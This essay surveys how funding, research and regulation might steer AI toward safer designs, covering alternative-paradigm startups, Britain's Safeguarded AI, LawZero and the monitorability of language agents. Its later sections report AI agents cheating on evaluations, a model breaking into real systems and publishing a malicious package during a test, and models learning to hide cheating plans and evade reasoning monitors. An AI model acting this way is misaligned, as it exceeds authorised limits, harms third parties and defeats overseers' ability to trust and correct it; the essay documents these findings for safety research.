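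Many researchers doubted that the present approach would be enough to reach AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

These were opinions as of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, more than doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of AGI. A sceptic could fairly reply that it still could not store new long-term memories. Whether the sceptics were wrong also depends on what counts as a current approach. Much of the recent progress came from reasoning and from training after the first stage. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean larger models trained on more text could have doubted them without ruling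 out that progress.

The survey also weakens the inference that language models are popular because researchers expect them to lead to AGI. Most respondents doubted the approach, yet the number of papers on it kept rising. A researcher can expect language models to fall short of AGI and still work on them, because the models are useful now and the field offers jobs.

### What would happen if scaling stalled?

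In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if language models can't become AGI, that may not delay AGI by much. He starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so Alexander expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same rule gives sixteen years for an advance of that size.

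Those are middle estimates, and the advance could come much sooner. Under the rule, if the last advance came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is t / (a + t). For the transformer, the chance within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25 percent. For deep learning, the chance within five years is 5 / (16 + 5), or about 24 percent. These agree with Alexander's figures. The method is crude because it relies on a single past interval in each case and on a judgement about which advances count. Alexander thinks progress will be faster, since the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will increasingly help them.

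Alexander thinks a new paradigm would catch up quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. Leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few months in confusion, trying the proposals they already had, and then scale up whichever one worked.

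If Alexander is right, companies would drop language models within months for something better. But the hardware lottery complicates the claim that they could run a new paradigm on their existing computing power. They could if it relied on matrix multiplication, but a paradigm that ran as badly on GPUs as capsule networks did would need new chips, which by Hooker's figures would add two or three years. Companies in a hurry would first try the proposals that suited their chips. A paradigm that needed different hardware, or that nobody had developed far enough to test, would therefore be at its greatest disadvantage just when the field was most willing to change.

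### Companies that are trying something else

In 2025 and 2026, investors put large sums into companies developing such alternatives. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of his company, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion. LeCun considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

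David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round, at a $5 billion valuation. The company has since hired six senior people, four of them from DeepMind.

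Other world-model companies have attracted money. Odyssey raised $310 million (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). In September, Emulate was reportedly in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised far more. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), reports that it had raised $7 billion before Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest more, an amount several newspapers put at $5 billion. SSI has no product, and 33 people list it as their employer on LinkedIn. It expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year with Nvidia's help.

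It isn't clear whether SSI is pursuing an alternative approach. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, describes Sutskever as looking for a route completely different from today's language models, with learning mechanisms closer to those of the brain. A month later, the Globes headline *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested the opposite. The company keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Excluding SSI, the completed investments in AMI Labs, Ineffable and Odyssey come to about $2.4 billion. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so each of the two larger companies could afford only a few attempts on that scale.

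These start-ups fit Alexander's account fairly well. LeCun, Silver and Sutskever all left large AI companies to pursue their ideas, as one would expect if such companies avoid new paradigms while scaling works. But other investors took the risk, so if scaling stalls, the start-ups may already have tested prototypes that a large company could copy or buy. The start-ups also show that experienced researchers can change direction. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was reaching a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models.

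The start-ups have mostly stayed with standard chips, however. Ineffable will use Nvidia GPUs at Google Cloud, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). SSI relied mainly on Google's TPUs and will now use Nvidia's chips as well. World Labs, a world-model company led by Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, already trains its models on GPUs from the chipmaker AMD. In September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to become part of AMD, with Li as AMD's chief scientist. The deal could eventually give a chipmaker a reason to design for world models, which no chipmaker ever had for capsule networks.

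Sutton's Oak Lab may depart furthest from current methods. An agent that learned continuously on 20 watts would not need a data centre full of GPUs. If Sutton built one, the largest companies would lose much of the advantage they get from owning so many chips.

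## How much can a funder, a researcher or a government change the direction?

Changing the direction of AI research means changing other people's decisions. A foundation can pay for an idea that no company wants, a researcher can move to another laboratory, and a government can make one design more expensive to sell. Their effect depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is usually much harder to find out than how much they spent.

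### Grants, prizes and guaranteed customers

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so it suits approaches too unproven for investors. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit laboratory, argues that groups with no plans to build larger models are well placed to explore alternatives, because they are outside the competition that keeps companies on one paradigm. The institute planned a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, which it hoped would match single large models in limited settings. This design divides a problem among small, separately checked components and has people oversee the connections between them.

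A small grant can show that a design works in limited settings, but someone else then has to pay to scale it up. This was also true of CIFAR's support for neural networks.

A prize lets a sponsor pay only for success, without guessing which method will win. But entrants use whatever works, so a sponsor who wants to steer research toward a different design has to require that design in the rules. François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024, with more than $1 million, partly because they thought language models were drawing effort away from new ideas. Entrants wrote programs to solve visual puzzles that were easy for people but very hard for the language models of the time. Most of the top entries that year adapted language models anyway, for instance by training them further on each new puzzle. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored even higher on a similar set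 of puzzles, at far greater expense.

In a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. They could say in advance what the vaccine had to do and test whether it did. A government could likewise promise to buy AI systems of a safer design, but it would first need a way to test which designs were safer. Governments also have other reasons to support AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announces the first two winners of a scheme for British companies, and a company could help with both defence and costs using AI of any design.

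### Researchers and computing power

Drago thinks the shortage of talented researchers limits AI more than money does, which would give researchers a good deal of power over its direction. Drago says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, after a refusal, reportedly had to add half a billion more. Such an offer reflects the researcher's value to one company competing with others, but AI might be little different without that researcher, because someone else may have the same idea a little later.

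A researcher probably has more influence in a small field. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit trying to build a different kind of AI, had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). One more good scientist would make a noticeable difference there and a much smaller one at a company that already employs a thousand. But scientists in a small group may not have the computers to test their ideas.

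Providing computing power is therefore a separate way to influence the direction of AI research, and Nvidia has begun to use it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of Nvidia computing resources for training and testing parts of its system. In October Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). These gifts help people who could not otherwise run large experiments. They help less with approaches that are poorly suited to Nvidia's chips, such as capsule networks, so they mostly help researchers explore more approaches within deep learning.

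Governments often combine several ways of influencing research. The Government of Canada (2025) describes a project led by Britain that offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing power and introductions to private investors. The project supports methods for keeping advanced AI under human oversight, and developers could add many of these methods to the systems they already build. Britain also gave £60 million to laboratories at Oxford and University College London in June 2026. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, explains that Britain cannot compete with the largest companies on money and computing power alone.

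### Rules that favour one design

Regulation can affect companies that don't want grants. Its effect on direction depends on what triggers the rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, if they train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold mostly catches large models, whatever their design, and the duties cost little compared with developing such a model. A rule that required AI systems to keep their reasoning readable would do more to change the direction, because it would burden only designs that reason without words.

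The most successful rule of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies could make substitutes at a reasonable price, and production of CFCs has almost ended. CFCs are a much simpler product than AGI, but a regulator who wanted to penalise one design of AGI would also need an affordable substitute, so it makes sense to fund research on the alternative before restricting the leading design. Sandbrink and colleagues recommend considering the order in which technologies are developed in both research funding and regulation.

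### Solar power

Solar power is the best-documented case in which governments made a cleaner technology competitive with a dirtier one. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It was far too expensive for ordinary electricity, but satellites, and later remote telephone stations, needed power at almost any price. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government bought panels in batches and demanded better quality each time. Japan began a research programme in 1974, and in 1994 it started paying up to half the cost of rooftop systems.

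Germany spent the most on solar power when it mattered. From 2000, German law required grid operators to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times the wholesale price. Electricity customers paid the difference, which came to roughly €100 billion for the panels installed by 2011. Chinese companies built huge factories to meet this demand, often with help from local governments.

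A solar panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and about $0.38 in 2019, in constant dollars. Over the same period, the total capacity ever produced rose about two-million-fold, or 21 doublings. The price fell by a factor of about 280, an average fall of about 23 or 24 percent with each doubling.

The correlation doesn't prove that production caused the fall. Research also made cells more efficient, and cheaper panels attracted more buyers. In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60 percent of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. On that estimate, steering worked, but it took about forty years from the first large programmes until solar power could compete with new coal and gas plants in much of the world. Renewables produced about a third of all electricity in 2024, though Drago writes that they now produce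 close to half. Hydroelectric dams supplied the largest part of that renewable electricity, and solar panels supplied about a fifth of it.

AGI lacks several features that made this possible for solar power. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel runs a refrigerator as well as one from coal, so customers were willing to switch once solar was cheap enough, though they also needed power at night. AI systems differ in what they can do, and a company may reject a safer one that writes slightly worse code. Solar panels also had small groups of buyers who would pay for an immature product. A safer AGI design might find similar buyers, for instance in hospitals or power stations, but general-purpose systems already compete for that work.

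Solar power's competitors also improved slowly. The cost of electricity from coal changed little over those forty years, so each fall in the price of panels narrowed the gap. If the leading approach to AGI instead halved its costs every year, a rival that became 23.5 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production would need about 2.6 doublings a year to keep pace (0.765^2.6 ≈ 0.5). Its cumulative production would have to grow about sixfold every year, compared with growth of about 40 percent a year for solar panels.

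### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 and has backed it with £59 million. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. People would write a mathematical model of the grid and define precisely what counted as safe. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid and prove that it met those conditions. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that wrote it.

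ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would convince scientists that AI with numerical safety guarantees was a workable research path. Its larger goal, Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, was a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to pay a team to train AI systems for this work. It moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to software tools for writing and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading companies' models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would "come online soon by default". He had already thought he would probably reject every applicant.

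ARIA's programmes are supposed to pursue things that are unlikely to happen without ARIA. By that standard, Dalrymple was right to cancel a large part of the programme. Cancelling it for this reason was also unusually candid for a public agency.

The agency later cancelled a planned round of grants for uses such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because companies were selling access to general-purpose models. The programme had assumed that companies might keep the most dangerous AI off the open market, in which case gatekeepers could have become a normal way to use it. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce software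 with proofs of correctness.

The programme has yet to show what this approach can do at scale. One early team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration in late 2025 was a firewall with a proof that it was secure. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed in September 2026 that several theory projects had closed, others were continuing and money for cybersecurity was still available. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

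Safeguarded AI began as an attempt to change how the world builds and uses powerful AI, but it has become a way to check what existing AI produces. Dalrymple expects leading companies to use its free tools to train their next models to write proofs. That may well make AI safer, but it would not change the direction of AI development.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and had raised $30 million, which Bengio thought would last about 18 months. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments promised it more money. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, writes that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) says "up to"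 C$300 million, so the final sum could be smaller. The money will pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and computing facilities in Canada.

LawZero wants to train its system, Scientist AI, only to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. The system would get no reward for what happens after it answers, whereas today's developers reward models for answers that people like or that complete a task. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026) argues formally that LawZero's approach would rarely produce a dangerous system if certain assumptions hold.

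Bengio and colleagues did not present a finished system. An essential step would convert ordinary text into labelled statements, so that "the earth is flat" on a website becomes a record that somebody claimed the earth is flat. They list what this step must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it.

LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail for existing language models. Patriquin reports that this is the immediate goal, and that the guardrail would estimate whether an agent's next action was likely to cause harm and block it if the risk was too high. Catherine Saine, a vice-president of LawZero, hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and says that LawZero may eventually have a completely new model of its own. A competitive new model could change the path to AGI, but a guardrail would not. The guardrail may still be a sensible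 first step, since it could bring in customers and evidence long before LawZero could afford to compete with the largest companies.

LawZero raised public money partly because its aims also suited governments with different goals. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. Germany and Japan also had several reasons for supporting solar power, including energy security and industrial jobs. A funder who can find such allies will have more influence, though the allies may later insist on their own goals.

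### How small are these sums?

In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres and chips for AI. They planned to spend considerably more in 2026.

| Programme | Sum | Approximate value in US dollars | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, mid-2024 to late 2027 | $79 million | under 2 hours |
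| LawZero's government funding | up to C$300 million | $215 million | about 5 hours |
| Nvidia's gift to British safety research | $250 million of computing power over five years | $250 million | about 5½ hours |

LawZero cannot win by outspending its competitors, because its entire government grant would pay for about one leading AI system, with nothing left for failed attempts or for computers to serve customers. If Scientist AI works, a large company or several governments will have to adopt it before it can replace other designs.

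The comparison is much less informative about whether LawZero can find a better design. Most of the $400 billion pays for running and enlarging systems of a known kind. New ideas can be cheap to test, as the transformer was. Its inventors trained their larger model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips. That is about 670 chip-hours, or perhaps $1,000 at the rental prices of the time. Salaries and failed experiments cost more, but LawZero could easily afford work on that scale.

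A fairer comparison might be with other funding for alternatives to language models. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Odyssey raised about $2.4 billion, roughly eight times the combined budgets of Safeguarded AI and LawZero. Investors chose those companies for their expected profits, so LawZero may account for a large share of the money that funds alternative designs specifically because they might be safer. This counts in LawZero's favour if its design is safer, but it isn't evidence of the design's safety.

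### How soon would others have found the transformer?

A researcher or company can also influence AI by deciding what to publish. Fletcher and Khan look for "leverage nodes", small changes in the history of AI with large later effects. Google's publication of the transformer in June 2017 is an obvious candidate, since every leading language model descends from it. Whether it gave Google much leverage depends on how close other people were to inventing it themselves.

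Other researchers were quite close to inventing the transformer. In 2014, a group in Montreal that included Bengio had introduced attention as an addition to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Those networks trained slowly on graphics chips because each step depended on the one before, and several laboratories were looking for designs without this limit. DeepMind, which Google owned, published a translation system without recurrence in 2016. Facebook published another in May 2017, a month before the transformer, which combined attention with convolutional layers that processed all the words at once. Other researchers had let the words in a sentence attend to one another. "Attention Is All You Need" combined these ideas and showed that a translation model could work without recurrence or convolution.

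If the transformer had not been introduced in 2017, somebody else would probably have reached a similar design within one to three years, because so many people were working on the same problem. Rediscovery can take much longer. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that is mathematically close to a simplified transformer, and hardly anyone built on it for decades. But by 2017 researchers had fast chips, large collections of text and a practical reason to look for such a design.

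Secrecy would not have delayed other companies for much longer. All eight of the paper's authors later left Google, and most founded or joined start-ups. Under California law, employers generally cannot bar former staff from working for a competitor, and people remember how a design works even if they take no documents with them.

A delay of a year or two might still have affected the direction of AI a little. Language models would have been developed even without the transformer. By early 2017, researchers at OpenAI had already trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in product reviews, and other groups soon pre-trained recurrent networks for general use. But recurrent networks gain less from extra computing power, so agents that learned to play games, which many people then considered the most promising route to AGI, might have kept more of the field's money and staff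 for longer. Google's decision therefore probably mattered more for timing than for direction. Withholding a discovery gains a company more time if nobody else is working on the same problem.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems have begun to do much of the work of exploring a new approach. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in 2026, rewrote a 16,000-line biology program without help, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Such work helps people who try a neglected approach most, because they have the least ready-made software.

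Suppose testing an idea takes five researchers two years, at $400,000 each per year, and $1 million of computing power. The total is $5 million. If AI systems did nine tenths of the researchers' work and cost $500,000 to run, the total would fall to $1.9 million. A foundation with $20 million could then test ten ideas instead of four.

A large company gains even more. It might have a thousand times the money of a non-profit but only 25 times as many researchers, because of the shortage of good researchers that Drago describes. Once AI systems do most of the research, the company could turn its money into more research by running more of them, and its advantage would move from 25 to 1 towards 1,000 to 1. Researchers who now influence a company by threatening to leave would also lose much of that power.

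Companies might use the extra capacity to explore alternatives themselves. But they would have little reason to choose a design for its safety unless customers or regulators demanded it, and they would start with designs that ran well on the chips they already owned. Automation could still help a non-profit that found a better design, because a company's AI systems could reproduce the result and rebuild the company's software around it much faster than human engineers could. Automated research therefore makes AI less dependent on old software and skills, but makes computing power more important. Part of this change has already affected Safeguarded AI. Better models made one of its projects unnecessary, but also made it more realistic to write proofs on a large scale.

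In such a world, leverage will probably shift from funders who mainly pay salaries to those who can supply computing power. For LawZero, the agreement with Canadian data centres may come to matter more than the number of scientists it can hire.

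## Are some kinds of AGI safer than others?

A funder can steer AI towards safety only if some designs are less dangerous than others of equal ability. Ability has to be equal because a weaker system usually does less harm whatever its design. Whether a design is safer also depends on the danger being considered, since people might lose control of an AGI, or somebody might use an obedient one to do harm. Most arguments for safer designs concern the loss of control.

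### Language agents

In 2023, when language agents were new and unreliable, some safety researchers hoped that developers would build AGI as a language agent. One was Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training AI on human judgements. *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?* quotes his guess that, at any given level of ability, the world would be safer with better agents built on smaller language models.

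Suppose a company wants an AI system to write market reports. It could train a very large model until it wrote good reports, without knowing how the model produced them. Or it could take a smaller model and write software that splits the job into finding sources, summarising each one, comparing them and drafting the text. A person can check each step, and the results pass from one step to the next in plain language.

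Christiano thought a smaller model was less likely to be capable of deceptive alignment, which means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. Overseers could also inspect an agent's steps, and developers would gain less from rewarding it purely for outcomes, which teaches a system to use whatever means work. He thought such agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its developers intended. Critics answered that developers would get better results by training the whole agent on long tasks and rewarding the final outcome, and that its steps would then be much harder for people to follow.

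Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a similar argument the same year in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their main example is a group of agents that other researchers had placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consisted of a language model, a file of sentences and a program that connected the two.

1. The agent recorded its observations in the file as ordinary sentences.
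2. The language model scored these memories for importance and picked out the relevant ones.
3. It drew general conclusions from them and added those to the file.
4. Each day it wrote a plan based on the agent's memories and goals, and revised the plan as things happened.

One agent began the day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the town was discussing his chances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought three old problems would become much easier because an agent's goals, beliefs and plans were stored as sentences in a file.

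- Reward misspecification means that the reward does not match what the developers want. Researchers once rewarded a program for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the brick over instead. A user can simply tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.
- Goal misgeneralisation means that a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. A program that learned to open chests where keys were scarce went on collecting keys when it had far more than it needed. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless.
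- Uninterpretability means that nobody can tell why a system acts as it does. Goals are very hard to find among a network's weights, but anyone can read the agent's file.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then revised philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AGI would escape human control with catastrophic results. Each probability below assumes that AGI exists and that the conditions listed above it hold.

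| Condition | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

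These reductions depend heavily on being able to read the agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered the third probability because people, or simpler AI systems, could detect a dangerous plan and disable the agent. If that didn't work, the third probability would return to 0.40 and the overall chance would be 0.5 percent or 3.7 percent. If developers also went back to shaping agents with rewards, the first probability might return to 0.40, which would raise the overall chance to 5 to 7 percent and undo most of the improvement.

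They thought the language model inside an agent could hardly pursue a secret goal, because nobody would tell it that its answers controlled an agent, and people could read any scheme it stored in the file. A trusted older model could also check each plan. They were not very worried by a 2023 experiment in which models justified their answers without mentioning a hint that had biased them. They argued that agents would not receive biased prompts, and they had failed to reproduce the result with GPT-4.

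A reader of the version Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted online pointed out that Christiano's earlier proposals for securing the underlying model had required a lot of resources, and asked whether language agents could do without such protection. A philosopher named Yum objected that an agent that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was only about losing control.

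### What agents did in 2026

Language agents succeeded commercially, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected. But companies built them differently from the agents in Smallville, using reinforcement learning on long tasks to train the models to act as agents, much as Christiano's critics had predicted. A badly chosen reward could therefore shape an agent's behaviour even when its user stated the goal in plain English.

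For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the AI-evaluation non-profit METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes its finding that the agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In his view, developers in effect reward agents for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and cheating is one way to do this. Serious reward hacking thus arrived before agents could replace people at most work. That counts against Christiano's forecast, though less against the design he had in mind, which relied on steps that people could check.

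The most detailed evidence comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic examined four cases where its models broke into real computer systems during tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The evaluators told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

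Mythos 5 needed an email address, but signing up for one required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, found none, and used a free email service instead. It then used that address to open an account at PyPI, the public collection that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

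Throughout, the model wrote that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic edited the evidence in the record and reran the model from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to take it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, which is close to the problem Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had set aside in 2023.

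The incident also weakens the case for their proposal that a second model check the agent's plans. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed this case because the reasoning led the monitor to judge that the harm was not real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, caught such behaviour reliably.

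Other findings fit the optimists' view better. In all four incidents the models stuck to their task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, but it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, as one would expect if plain-language limits work. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

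Newer models also did better. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Reinforcement learning may help fix the problem as well as contribute to it. Biased reasoning did not become more common during this training, and it became less common when Anthropic added training tasks aimed at good behaviour. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

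All four incidents happened in exercises that asked a model to attack computers, with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But such incidents can happen without a configuration error. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in similar tests, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

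None of this was a catastrophe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

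If language agents have a fairly good record today mainly because their abilities are limited, that record is weak evidence about language agents that reach AGI, which would not have those limits. Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has merely learned to do well on the tests.

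### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models gave language agents a further advantage. An agent's plan is only a summary, but its chain of thought may show how it arrived at the plan. An agent that is about to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program will often write that it intends to, so a monitor can stop it before it acts.

The way transformers work gives some reason to trust what they write, because on hard problems some of their reasoning has to appear in the text. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or part of a word it produces. If it has 100 layers, it can do roughly 100 steps of reasoning in sequence before it has to write something. To solve a problem that needs 5,000 such steps, it must write down intermediate results and read them back.

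But a model's written reasoning may not stay readable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning an opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Developers could switch to a design that carries its intermediate results as lists of numbers instead of words. They could also teach a model to hide its intentions by penalising it for stating them. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for writing that it planned to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan.

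By late 2026 the advantage was shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 also considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret.

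OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed the same pattern. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described it as both more capable and better at avoiding monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. If that holds generally, a model's reasoning becomes somewhat less readable whenever companies improve the underlying model, even if they do nothing to hide it.

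This result supports half of Christiano's advice. A weaker model has to write more down, so an agent that gets its ability from tools and well-chosen steps should be easier to monitor than one that gets it from a stronger model. But companies have improved their models as well as the software around them, and the stronger models have eroded this benefit.

Developers could still decide to protect readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that they might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It also describes a conflict between relying on readable reasoning and another safety method, process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps instead of good outcomes. Process supervision should discourage cheating, but it may require developers to train the chain of thought directly, and a model trained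 that way may write what its overseers like to read.

### Brain-like AGI

Some people who want to build AGI by copying how the brain learns think it would be inherently safe. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns a model of the world that is like a map, in that it can show a route but has no goals of its own. He thinks the drives that make people dangerous come from older parts of the brain, which engineers can leave out.

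Byrnes accepts much of this anatomy but thinks brain-like AGI would be very dangerous. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the cortex begins with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function, a rule that scores what happens to a person. Pain scores badly, and eating when hungry scores well. Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from this rule.

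A brain-like AGI without a reward function would therefore be useless. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go. If its programmers had set every reward to zero, it would have made random moves forever. Customers want an AGI that can found a company or invent a new field of science, and Byrnes thinks a system will do such things only if it wants to. Programmers will have to write a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that would reliably make an AGI care whether people live or die.

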